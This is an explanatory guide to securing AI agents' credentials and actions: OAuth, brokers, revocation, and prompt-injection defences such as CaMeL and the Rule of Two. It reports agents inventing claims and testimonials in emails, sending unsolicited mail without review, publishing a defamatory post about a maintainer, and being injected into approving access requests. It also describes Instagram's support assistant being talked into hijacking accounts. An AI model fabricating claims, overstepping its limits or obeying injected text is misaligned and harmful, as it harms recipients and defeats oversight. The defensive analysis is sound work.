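The non-profit Sage runs the AI Village, a public experiment that began in April 2025. A group of agents pursue goals set by the organisers, usually for a week at a time. Each agent has its own computer and Google account. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, writes in *How the AI Village works* that each agent's memory continues from one goal to the next.

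In June 2025 an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro could not get into its Google account. It asked Google for help in a public post on Twitter, now called X, and included its password to prove that it owned the account. Twitter immediately suspended its Twitter account, as AI Digest's *Holiday* reports. The agent disclosed the password through its own poor judgment about how to prove ownership, without an attacker being involved.

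That account comes from a summary written by a language model, and the organisers warn that their summaries may contain errors. At least one is wrong about a campaign in October 2025. According to that summary, on the AI Digest timeline, no charity replied, but the organisers' own article describes two replies from Heifer International.

AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude agents attempted to send about 300 emails in two campaigns, over a total of two weeks. The first campaign promoted a tool that helps people check whether they qualify for benefits. The second, a few weeks later, promoted a puzzle game to journalists. Most of the messages contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

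The errors grew as the agents repeated them. Heifer International had declined to use the benefits tool, but one agent told the others that the charity's reply counted as "social proof". Agents later claimed in emails that Heifer had validated the tool and was using it around the world. One agent sent this false version even though its memory held both the rejection it had received from Heifer and the other agent's favourable claim. The agents also made up user numbers and testimonials for the game. An agent running on Gemini sent only truthful emails, though it sent just seven, which is a small sample.

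In December the organisers asked the agents to perform as many acts of kindness as they could and to get confirmation that people appreciated each one. The agents began sending thank-you emails to well-known programmers. On the first day one sent 24 and another sent 11, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). They carefully checked that each message had reached the Sent folder. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, replied "Stop," and the agents received almost no sign that anyone was pleased.

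Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go, complained publicly about an email an AI agent had sent him. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's published logs to reconstruct how it was sent. The agent found Pike's address in the public record of a code change. Over the next six minutes, it filled in the recipient, subject and text across several sessions, leaving itself notes on what remained to be done. It then pressed "send", which didn't require a person's approval, and began looking for the next recipient.

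Willison objected mainly to this lack of review. He expected agents to make mistakes, but thought that only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time. The email named the AI Village, but its sender name and signature were "Claude Opus 4.5", and some readers blamed Anthropic, which had no part in the experiment. According to a notice at the end of the email, the project publishes conversations with its agents by default, so a complaint sent in reply could appear online.

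Binksmith answered that the agents needed email accounts because the project studies how they handle real tasks, such as organising events. He thought the emails had wasted little time overall, but accepted that the organisers should have acted sooner, when the agents first wrote to charities. The organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited email, and soon extended the ban to comments and code contributions on GitHub. Willison at first thought they should have disabled the email accounts instead. He then realised that an agent with an unrestricted browser could sign up for a new mailbox, so the agents needed some instruction in any case.

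By mid-2026 the organisers had added a tool for requesting approval. Before messaging a new person or posting on a website meant for humans, an agent must submit the text and any recipient. The organisers approve it only if they expect it to be of substantial value to the recipient. This answers Willison's main objection, but Binksmith describes the rule as an instruction, so an agent that ignored it could apparently still press "send". Agents also need no approval to answer someone who wrote first, which makes conversation easier but still lets attackers reach them by writing first, as those in *Agents of Chaos* did.

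### The Moltbook leak

An agent's messages can also leak from the platform that carries them. In early February 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's entire database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database exposed private messages between agents, 1.5 million authentication tokens and 35,000 email addresses. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

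Moltbook's database included 4,060 private conversations, and Neowin's *Moltbook had an exposed database with over 20000 emails* reports that some contained readable keys for OpenAI's services. Running the agent in a well-configured virtual machine would not have protected such a key, because the agent had copied it to someone else's server. Replacing the Moltbook token would not have helped either, since the OpenAI key would have kept working until the owner cancelled it.

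Intruders could also change the database, so they could have added hostile instructions to Moltbook posts by accounts that other agents already followed. An agent that read such a post and trusted the account would have had no sign that someone else had written the instructions.

About 17,000 people were behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of roughly 88 each. Techzine reports that anyone could register agents in bulk, and that a person could post as an agent because Moltbook had no way to check whether a poster was human. The number of registrations is therefore a poor measure of how many agents were active, and a striking post is weak evidence of what agents do without human direction.

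### An attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account belonging to an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the code faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post that accused him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). The post claimed that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

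The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* describes how the agent searched Shambaugh's past contributions for material to support a charge of hypocrisy. The search made the attack more personal than a stock insult and required no access to private data. The news site Ars Technica later withdrew an article about the case because it contained quotations that an AI tool had made up. Shambaugh then had to deal with errors in the press coverage as well as the original post.

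The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent ran on OpenClaw in an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts. The operator claims not to have requested the post or read it before publication, and has apologised to Shambaugh. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that the agent acted alone, so the AI Incident Database (2026) lists the operator's and agent's roles as alleged.

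If the operator's account is accurate, the isolation protected the operator's computer and personal accounts but not Shambaugh. If it is inaccurate and a person ordered the post, the separate accounts made it easier for that person to blame the agent. In either case, Shambaugh had nobody to ask for a correction until the operator came forward. The operator could have prevented the attack by reading the blog post before it went online.

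### Platform rules for automated accounts

Platforms place some duties on people who automate accounts. GitHub's 2025 terms required a human to register every account, but allowed that person to set up a "machine account" for automated tasks and made them responsible for what it did. The person was therefore answerable to GitHub, but someone in Shambaugh's position cannot learn from the rule who that person is.

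X's rules in 2025 went further on labelling, requiring the operator of an automated account to disclose that it was a bot and who was responsible for it. They allowed automated replies only to people who had asked for them or clearly shown that they wanted them, and they prohibited automation that operated the website instead of using X's official programming interface. An owner could therefore lose their account if an agent clicked through X in their browser, even if all its posts were harmless. Discord likewise prohibited automating ordinary user accounts and provided separate, visibly marked accounts for bots.

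Email has no equivalent label. Google's stricter 2024 requirements for bulk senders apply only to those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. The AI Village agents attempted to send about 300 emails in two weeks. An agent can annoy many people while staying far below Google's threshold, so the owner needs to set a lower limit. Platforms also revise their terms often, so an owner should read the current version before connecting an agent.

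### Working limits

The researcher should first create accounts used only for this project, so that an attacker who takes over the agent can't reach the researcher's own correspondence or password resets. The profile and email signature should disclose that an AI writes the messages and name a person who will answer complaints. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI Village agent, did most of this when it asked for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum's site for bots. It identified itself as an AI and named AI Digest as the organisation that ran it. A clearer label on the email to Pike would not have made it welcome, but it would have directed his complaint to the right people.

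The software should recognise the researcher by a stable account ID and check it for every message, including the first one in a new channel. The agent can still answer requests from anyone else, but those requests should not be able to change its files, reveal other people's mail or add members to a list. The ID offers no protection if someone takes over the researcher's account, so the researcher also needs a way to stop the agent without having to persuade it, such as logging in to the hosting service and shutting down the virtual machine.

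Drafting and posting should require separate permissions. The agent can write a reply and place it in a queue, and the researcher or a separate program sends it. This separation fails if the agent also has a logged-in browser, where it can click "send" itself. The reviewer has to see the recipient, the full text and the evidence for any factual claims. A reviewer who saw only the email about Heifer International would have had no reason to doubt that the charity had validated the tool. A link to the charity's actual reply would have exposed the error.

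The researcher can keep the number of reviews manageable by letting the agent send routine answers to participants automatically, if the answers use approved text and go only to the person who asked. Messages to new recipients, public posts and attachments are worth reviewing individually because they carry most of the risk in the cases above.

Limits on volume reduce the damage from mistakes that review misses. The AI Village ran on weekdays, so a limit of five new recipients a day for the whole group would have allowed 50 emails in two weeks instead of about 300. If the limit had applied to each of the four agents separately, they could still have sent 200. The mail software could also have paused after several messages bounced, which would have revealed the invented addresses early. Incoming mail needs a limit too, as the ten large attachments showed. These measures would not have helped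 Shambaugh, because a single post did the damage.

Some owners want their agents to send large volumes of email. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) describes a sharp rise in emails that appear to come from people who asked an AI to find hundreds of writers and send each one a personalised promotion. Because the owner wants these emails sent, a sending limit that the owner can remove will not protect the people who receive them. Those people depend on the mail provider, which can count messages across accounts.

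A person should hold the recovery address and phone number for every account, and the agent should not have access to either. If recovery messages go to the agent's mailbox, an attacker who controls the agent can lock the researcher out. The researcher also needs to know how the platform restores accounts, because attackers can target that process too, as happened in the Instagram hijackings that involved Meta's support assistant.

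The recovery details help only with accounts that the researcher knows about. AI Village agents have used their Google accounts to join Substack, Twitter and the merchandise service Printful, and Binksmith reports that an agent sometimes drops a Twitter account from its memory and never uses it again. The account stays open, with its followers, messages and password. The researcher should keep a separate list of accounts and require approval before the agent opens a new one.

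## Granting, narrowing and withdrawing credentials

The new mailbox and social-media account keep the agent away from the researcher's own correspondence, but the researcher still has to give the agent access to both accounts. The method of access affects how much of each account the agent can use, whose name appears in the logs, and how easily the researcher can revoke the access.

### Four ways to give an agent access

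The simplest way to give an agent access to an account is to share the password. The agent can then do almost anything the owner can do, including changing the password, and the provider's logs show only that the owner logged in.

Many services also accept a key, a long string that a program sends instead of a password. Agent software usually keeps keys in a settings file or in environment variables, values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Neither place is very private. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested coding agents including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that one process could read another's environment variables if the same user ran both. Installed skills can often read these variables too. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) calls this ambient authority, because a skill gets all the access of the program that runs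 it, without anyone approving its use of a particular key.

An agent's local log of tool calls also keeps a copy of any key the agent includes in a message to an outside service, as *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) points out. The researcher therefore has to cancel the key at the service that issued it, because deleting it from the settings file leaves the logged copy usable.

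An agent in the researcher's browser can use the sessions already open there. The remaining method is a delegated token, a separate credential that the service issues for the agent, with its own limits and expiry time.

| Method | What the agent can reach | How the owner can narrow it | Can the service's logs tell the agent from the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed password | Almost the whole account, including its settings | Only by giving the agent a separate account | No |
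| Copied key | Whatever the service lets that key do | By choosing a restricted key, if the service offers one | Only if nobody else uses the key |
| Logged-in session | Everything the site offers a logged-in user | Only by giving the agent a separate account | Usually not |
| Delegated token | The data and actions the owner approved | By scope, service and expiry time | Usually, because the service knows which program received the token |

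Companies often run an agent under a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. This lets the logs distinguish the agent's actions from its users' actions, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that such accounts tend to have long-lived credentials and permanent permissions that nobody reviews. It recommends giving each agent its own short-lived identity and a token that specifies the person it acts for, the task, the permitted tools and destinations, a budget and an expiry time. Most delegated tokens today contain much less information.

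### How OAuth delegates access

OAuth is the usual standard for delegated tokens. It lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Suppose the agent needs to see the researcher's calendar to schedule interviews:

1. The agent's software opens the calendar provider's authorisation page and names the scopes it wants, such as permission to read events.
2. The researcher logs in on that page and approves the request. The provider sees the password, but the agent does not.
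3. The provider sends the software a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token with the approved scopes and an expiry time.
4. The software sends the token with every request, and the calendar service refuses anything outside the scopes.
5. When the token expires, the software can obtain another with a longer-lived refresh token, if the provider issued one. The researcher can cancel the whole arrangement without changing the password.

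A scope can express very little, however. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of "files.read", which lets an agent read files but does not limit which documents it reads, how often, for what purpose or whom it sends them to. The permission also does not end when the task does.

Many services offer only broad scopes. Gmail has a scope for sending mail but none that limits the recipients, so an agent that can answer participants can also write to journalists. On GitHub, an older type of token that can read private code covers every private repository its owner can reach, while a newer type can be limited to chosen repositories. If a service has only broad scopes, the researcher can keep only this project's files in the account. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets software request permission for something as specific as one payment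 of a stated amount, but only where the service supports it.

OAuth also relies on a person to approve the request, but an agent with a logged-in browser can approve it itself. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested this by adding a two-sentence note to a web page that browser agents read during a task. In all 73 attack runs without a defence, agents on two commercial models either approved an access request not mentioned in the task or registered an outside address to receive notifications. When the researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise such access, 7 of 10 attacks on the approval page still succeeded.

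The test used one local website with invented accounts, so the 100% rate may not hold on other sites. The test does show that a recorded approval is weak evidence that a person approved. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes that the person read a plain-language summary of the permissions and sign it with a passkey, a login credential that people typically unlock with a fingerprint or a PIN. An agent that controlled only the browser could not complete that step. Each service would have to add support for it.

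### The confused deputy

An agent can still use a carefully limited token on behalf of the wrong person. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy (1988) illustrates this with an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers who ran its compiler, a program that turns source code into a runnable program, could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write files there.

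The company's billing file was in the same directory. A customer entered that file's name as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traced the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote statistics with the company's permission and debugging output with the customer's, but it had no way to tell the operating system which permission it was using. He favoured using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their output file, but they couldn't give it one for the billing file because they wouldn't have one.

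Meta's support assistant for Instagram had a similar problem in 2026. To help people who had lost access to their accounts, it could change an account's email address and start a password reset. The Indian Express (2026) reports that attackers gave it a victim's username and asked it to link an email address they controlled. The assistant sent a code to that address and offered a password reset once the attackers entered it, even though the code showed only that they could read mail sent there.

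The attackers took over accounts including those of the Obama White House and the cosmetics chain Sephora. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected and date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that Meta considers this number an upper limit, because some requests may have come from the accounts' real owners. According to This Week in Security, the attackers could read direct messages and reach linked accounts.

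Early coverage, including The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, said the attackers bypassed two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. TechNadu's *Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hijacked via the Meta AI Support Tool Exploit*, drawing on Meta's later letter to the authorities, says they targeted accounts without it. If the letter is right, two-factor login would have protected many of the victims.

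The attackers asked the assistant directly for something that its tools should have blocked. Some reports called this prompt injection, although the attackers did not have to hide an instruction in anything the assistant read. Meta blamed a bug in separate code, which never checked whether the email address belonged to the account. That check belonged in the software that sent the reset link, though a more cautious model might have turned some attackers away. Meta switched the assistant off, removed the faulty code, cancelled the reset links and made affected users choose new passwords.

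A general repair is to check each action against three sets of permissions:

**permitted actions = requester's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ the task's needs**

The symbol ∩ means that an action must belong to every set. Suppose a participant asks the researcher's agent to move her interview to Thursday. She may change her own appointment, read her own transcript and withdraw from the study. The agent can change any appointment and read any transcript, but the researcher has not let it handle withdrawals. The task requires only changing her appointment, which is the only action in all three sets. The agent therefore can't change other people's appointments, because she has no right to change them, or send out a transcript, because the task doesn't require it.

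On Instagram, a stranger has no right to change the email address on someone else's account, so the assistant's broad powers would not have mattered. But an owner who has lost access also cannot log in to prove who they are, so the software needs another check, such as a confirmation sent to the old address or to a device the owner has used before. Someone who has lost both will have to wait for a slower review.

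The formula also requires identifying the requester separately for each action. Tymshare's customers had no right to write to the statistics file, so a compiler that applied the customer's rights to every write could not have recorded any statistics. The company was the requester for those writes. Similarly, an agent that makes the researcher's nightly backup while it answers a participant has to apply the researcher's rights to the backup.

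The set of permissions a task needs is the hardest to determine. If a model works it out from the conversation, an attacker who influences the model may be able to widen it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that cryptography can stop anyone from adding permissions to a token later, but a model may still have chosen the original ones. For routine work, the researcher can avoid this weakness by listing the permissions in advance.

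### Passing authority to other agents and later sessions

An agent may start sub-agents to do parts of a job. Ding and colleagues propose two rules for passing authority from one agent to another or from one session to the next. Under the first, which they call authority monotonicity, authority may shrink but may not grow without a new grant, and an expired or revoked permission cannot justify an action. For sub-agents, this means that every permission the child holds must also belong to its parent (child ⊆ parent).

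Their other rule, scope non-expansion, is that storing, summarising or retrieving a record may not silently widen its scope. Suppose the researcher lets the agent email this week's participants without review. A month later, the agent summarises its notes and writes "may email participants without review". Nobody granted this broader permission, but an agent that trusts the note will act on it.

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works and found that 72, about 17%, address authority, the fewest for any of the six properties they tracked. They caution that this percentage is an estimate. The share in the field as a whole may be lower, because they searched especially hard for work on governance. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of a narrower field, found only two papers on identity and the delegation of credentials.

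The rule child ⊆ parent may achieve little on its own, because a sub-agent with exactly the same access as its parent satisfies it. *Ring-0 by Default* tested current coding agents and found that, in all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder whenever its parent could. The rule stops a sub-agent from gaining access its parent lacks, but the owner also has to remove access the task doesn't need.

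OAuth token exchange, an extension to OAuth, lets a service swap one token for another that names both the person and the agent acting for them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that this can record a whole chain of delegation but does not narrow the permissions at each step. An owner could therefore have a complete log of who acted for whom even though every agent in the chain had too much access.

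Some newer designs enforce the narrowing. *Agent Authenticator* requires a sub-agent's services, actions and expiry time to fall within those of its parent. In *AgentKernel* (2026), the system software issues every sub-agent's credential and makes it expire no later than the parent's. Revoking the parent's credential also cancels all those below it.

Permissions that the agent keeps as notes in its memory are harder to withdraw. Many memory systems mark an outdated record as invalid instead of deleting it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) loaded five such systems with a cancelled policy and its replacement, then asked each an ordinary question. None reliably enforced the cancellation. Two always ranked the cancelled policy above the current one, and agents using those two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. The researcher should therefore keep permissions in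 the software that checks each action, where an old note cannot override them.

### Limits on time and use

If a thief steals a token at a random moment in its life, on average half of that life remains. The thief would have an average of 45 days with a 90-day token and 30 minutes with a one-hour token, a reduction by a factor of 2,160. This assumes that the owner never notices the theft and that the thief gets nothing else.

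Short-lived tokens lose their advantage if an attacker controls the agent itself, because a hijacked agent that is still running can request a new token every hour, as it does in normal work. Services can also bind a token to a private key that the agent holds, which makes it useless to someone who steals only the token. This doesn't stop an attacker who controls the agent, because the agent still has the key.

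The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, proposes letting an agent renew its token for more time but never for more permissions, and limiting the number of renewals. The limit would eventually stop a hijacked agent, but it would also interrupt an uncompromised one whose task took longer than expected, which might leave the work unfinished.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) argues that time limits are a poor way to restrict tokens used by fast software. If a revoked token still works for 60 seconds, a person who makes one request a second can make 60 more requests, while an agent that makes 100 a second can make 6,000. If the token instead allows 50 uses, the agent can make at most 50 requests after the revocation, however fast it runs. It then has to ask for a new token, and the service refuses.

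Parakhin's simulation produced exactly these totals of 6,000 and 50. When the service revoked the token at once but the news took five time steps to arrive, the agent made 500 more requests. These numbers follow from the simulation's assumptions, so they check the arithmetic but aren't evidence about a real service. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so ten sub-agents with 50 uses each could make 500 requests. Uses also vary in size, and a single one may be enough for an agent to send a defamatory message to a full mailing list, as Ash did.

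Stopping an agent does not always stop the work it has started. *Ring-0 by Default* found that Claude Code's command for stopping a task could report success while the process kept running. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents, each with a one-hour token. If the owner shuts down the assistant because it is introducing security flaws, the sub-agents can keep changing the code until their tokens expire.

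Deochake's design ends the sub-agents' authority when the parent process stops. The parent regularly produces a signed message called a heartbeat, which is unrelated to OpenClaw's scheduled checks. A sub-agent must present a recent heartbeat whenever it logs in to a service, and the service checks the heartbeat's age against its own clock. Once the parent stops, its last heartbeat soon becomes too old. With a heartbeat every ten seconds, as Deochake recommends, the sub-agents lose access within 40 seconds. Nobody has to contact them, and the service does not have to consult a central authority.

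Deochake tested this with 49 agents on four levels, and all of them lost access within the predicted time. The guarantee requires services to adopt the system, keep accurate clocks and know the parent's public key in advance. The parent's signing key also has to stay in protected hardware, because a thief who copied it could produce heartbeats indefinitely. A network failure that delays heartbeats will lock out honest sub-agents. A hijacked parent keeps producing valid heartbeats until someone notices and stops it.

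Revoking a credential can also leave earlier actions in progress. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may already have used the credential to create another token or start a job that keeps running. If the researcher cancels the agent's mail token on Friday, emails the agent already scheduled with a mailing service may still go out on Monday. The researcher can find such jobs only with a record of what the agent created with each credential.

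### Credential brokers

A credential broker is a separate service that uses a secret on the agent's behalf without showing it to the agent. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes one for healthcare agents, after an audit found keys scattered across their configuration files:

1. The broker runs in its own container beside the agent and holds all the keys.
2. The agent sends its request for an outside service to the broker, without a key.
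3. The broker checks whether the destination is on a permitted list and whether the request is too large or too frequent.
4. If the request passes, the broker adds the key and forwards it.
5. The broker returns the service's answer to the agent.

Someone who copies the agent's memory and logs will not find these keys. The agent also cannot paste a key into a private message, as some agents did on Moltbook. An attacker who hijacks the agent can send requests through the broker, but cannot take the key and use it after losing control of the agent.

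*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a commercial broker called Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code specified a service and completed a call to it without holding a reusable credential, and unrelated sites received no credential. The researchers ran the test in their own installation and made only requests that read data. The results support the claim that the broker hid the secret, but the researchers did not test whether it would block a harmful change.

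A broker cannot prevent misuse of an action it permits. Suppose the researcher's broker lets the agent email participants, and an attacker persuades the agent to tell them all that the study is cancelled. The recipients are on the list and the request is small, so the broker adds the credential and sends the message. Ding and colleagues similarly argue that strict control of credentials does not help if a poisoned memory record leads the agent to choose a permitted tool that is wrong for the situation.

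The researcher can make such misuse harder by having the broker enforce approved wording and a daily sending limit. The broker can also narrow a service's broad scopes. For example, Gmail's sending permission covers every address, but the broker can refuse any address not on the list of participants.

These rules work only if the agent cannot bypass the broker through its shell or a logged-in browser. The broker is also a valuable target because it holds many keys. *CB4A* (2026), a draft standard for agent credential brokers, argues against keeping long-lived credentials in one program. It cites an attack involving compromised versions of LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to language models. The attackers took an estimated 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities. A badly designed broker would also store long-lived credentials together, so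 the keys behind it should be narrow and short-lived too.

### Standards at the end of 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, as National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports. According to the consultancy IDMWORKS, the initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on how agents prove their identity.

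NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the same month, consists largely of questions, including whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, whether to tie it to particular hardware, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. NIST accepted comments until 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session on the feedback and NIST's next steps, reports more than 600 formal responses. The session took place on 10 November, so NIST was apparently still deciding how to proceed nine months after it published the questions.

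Engineers have proposed several standards. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) cites separate Internet-Drafts on agent certificates, agent identity, delegation and token revocation. An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone can submit, and it has no official standing unless the standards body approves it. If a service adopts one of these drafts now, other services could choose a different one.

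OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has a top-ten list of risks for AI agents. NHIMG, a publication about software and machine identities, cites the list to support checking an agent's access while the agent runs. The list can help an owner decide which risks to look for, but it does not define a token that services could accept.

The most practical progress has been in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Its authorisation rules build on OAuth 2.1, a revision of OAuth that leaves out some less secure options. According to the software company TinyFish, the June 2025 version of MCP introduced resource indicators. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) explains that these let an authorisation server restrict a token to one service. A malicious calendar tool therefore cannot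 reuse its token to read the researcher's mail.

That version left authorisation optional, however, and specified that tools running on the owner's computer should take their credentials from the environment. Such tools still depend on copied keys that other programs may be able to read. MCP also relies on each service to define its own scopes. If a file service's only read scope covers every file, an agent that connects to it through MCP can read them all.

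## Keeping untrusted content away from powerful actions

Even if a broker holds an agent's credentials and their scope is narrow, an attacker can persuade the agent to misuse an action it is allowed to take. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential does not establish which actions anyone has authorised. The owner can try to make the agent harder to persuade, or can design the system so that a stranger's text cannot affect which powerful actions the agent takes.

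### Training and filters

Developers train models to ignore instructions in documents, and they add filters that remove suspicious text. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither stops them all. *Bounded Agents* notes that in the 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, all 13 frontier models complied at least some of the time. It also cites TRAP, a benchmark on which attacks succeeded 13% to 43% of the time across six frontier models.

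Most benchmarks use a fixed list of attacks, which makes some defences look stronger than they are. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list with a program that revises its attacks. The program plants text in something the agent will read, such as a hotel review, and the only feedback it gets is whether the attack worked. A language model then uses the scores of earlier versions to guess what kind of defence is in use and write a new version.

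PIGuard, a filter built to detect prompt injections, blocked every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. When AutoDojo adapted the attacks, 28.0% succeeded. GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model, so that figure is a poor guide to current assistants, but the rise from zero shows how much testing with only fixed attacks can miss.

Five defences had nearly stopped the fixed attacks on this agent, but only one of them, Progent, remained effective against AutoDojo. Progent derives a list of permitted tool calls from the user's request and refuses all others, without trying to recognise attacks.

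A filter that has only the text to go on faces a limit that better training cannot remove. Suppose the researcher's agent reads a notice that Dana has a new email address. A genuine notice and a forged one may contain exactly the same words. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a bound that covers such cases:

**P(accept a genuine record) − P(accept a forged record) ≤ TV**

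TV is the total variation distance, which measures how well anyone could tell genuine records from forged ones by reading them. It is 0 if the two kinds look identical and 1 if they never look alike. If TV is 0.1 and a filter accepts 95% of genuine notices, it must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. If TV is 0, the filter accepts both kinds equally often. Commands are easier to catch, because a genuine change-of-address notice wouldn't normally contain orders to an AI. To tell the two notices about Dana apart, the software needs information from outside the text, such as proof of who sent each one.

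### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for the period until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. It lists three properties that an agent may have during a session:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input.
- B: the agent can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change things or communicate with the outside.

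An agent may work alone with any two of these properties. If a task needs all three in one session, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developers must have another reliable way to check them. The rule draws on the lethal trifecta, but property C also includes changing things, so the rule covers attempts to delete the researcher's files as well as attempts to steal them.

Meta gives an example of each pair. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's details (A and B), but asks before it books or pays. A research assistant browses freely and fills in forms (A and C) in a sandbox without the user's logins. A coding agent changes internal systems (B and C) but reads only material from vetted authors.

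Suppose the interview project's agent answers public replies on social media and also reads the project's mailbox. This agent has all three properties, because strangers write the replies and much of the mail, the mailbox contains private data, and the agent can post.

| Arrangement | Properties | What the researcher gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, with a person approving every post and email | A, B and C, supervised | Immediate replies |
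| A public agent that cannot open the mailbox | A and C | Public answers that draw on the project's mail |
| A mail agent that only writes drafts | A and B | Automatic email replies |
| A mail agent that reads only known senders' messages | B and C | Help with mail from new participants |

The public agent satisfies the rule only if the social-media account does not count as a sensitive system. That is debatable, because followers trust what appears under the project's name. Even if the agent satisfies the rule, a hostile reply could lead it to insult someone in public. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address spam, the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege. An agent that reads only known senders' messages can still receive untrusted text, because a colleague may forward a stranger's message or lose control of an account.

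Meta counts the properties within one session and restarts the count with each fresh context window. But shared memory can combine these properties, or the parts of the trifecta, across sessions. For example, the mail agent might note on Tuesday that a participant withdrew because of her divorce. If someone asks in public on Wednesday why the study has fewer interviews than planned, the public agent could find the note and use it to answer.

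The researcher therefore has to consider what is in memory as well as what the agent can open. If a session that read strangers' text could write to a memory store, every later session that reads the store has property A. If the store contains private data, any session that reads it has property B. Separate stores for the public agent and the mail agent prevent either from gaining these properties through the other's memory.

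The same care is needed when an agent's abilities change within a session. Meta allows an agent to browse the web and then open internal files if it first loses the ability to communicate. If the agent has persistent memory, its notes on those files must also stay out of later sessions in which it can communicate.

### Separating planning from reading

Splitting the work between agents means the researcher loses some useful combinations of abilities. Dividing the work within one agent lets it read untrusted text and act in the same task, without letting the text determine which actions it takes. In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the basic design, in which a privileged model plans from the owner's request and never sees untrusted content, while a quarantined model reads that content but has no tools.

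CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, adds a program that tracks where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose the researcher asks the agent to send Dana the draft, using the address in her latest email. But a stranger wrote that email under Dana's name, gave a false address and added an instruction to forward the interview transcripts.

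1. The privileged model receives the researcher's request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the latest email from Dana, extract an address, open the draft and send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable that the privileged model cannot see. It also tags the variable with its source and with the people who may read it.
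3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model and asks for an email address. The quarantined model may obey the stranger's instruction about the transcripts, but it has no tools, and its answer can only fill the place reserved for an address.
4. The interpreter copies the email's tags to the extracted address. The draft keeps its own tags, which list the researcher and the co-authors as permitted readers.
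5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter passes the tool call, its arguments and their tags to a policy, a small function that the developers wrote in advance. The policy allows or denies the call and gives a reason. Here it could deny any recipient whose address came from an unverified email.
6. The interpreter sends the draft only if the policy allows it.

From the third step onwards, the transcripts are safe because no line in the plan opens them. But the plan does send the draft, so without the tags and the policy, the stranger would still receive it. The developers have to get every such policy right. A policy that checked only whether the recipient's address was well-formed would let the agent send the draft to the stranger.

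Tracking can also miss some influences. Suppose a plan sets a value to "no", and a later line changes it to "yes" only if an email mentions money. If the email does not mention money, that line never runs. Software that adds tags only when it runs a line will then leave the "no" untagged, although the "no" reveals that the email does not mention money. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a gap of this kind in CaMeL's tracking.

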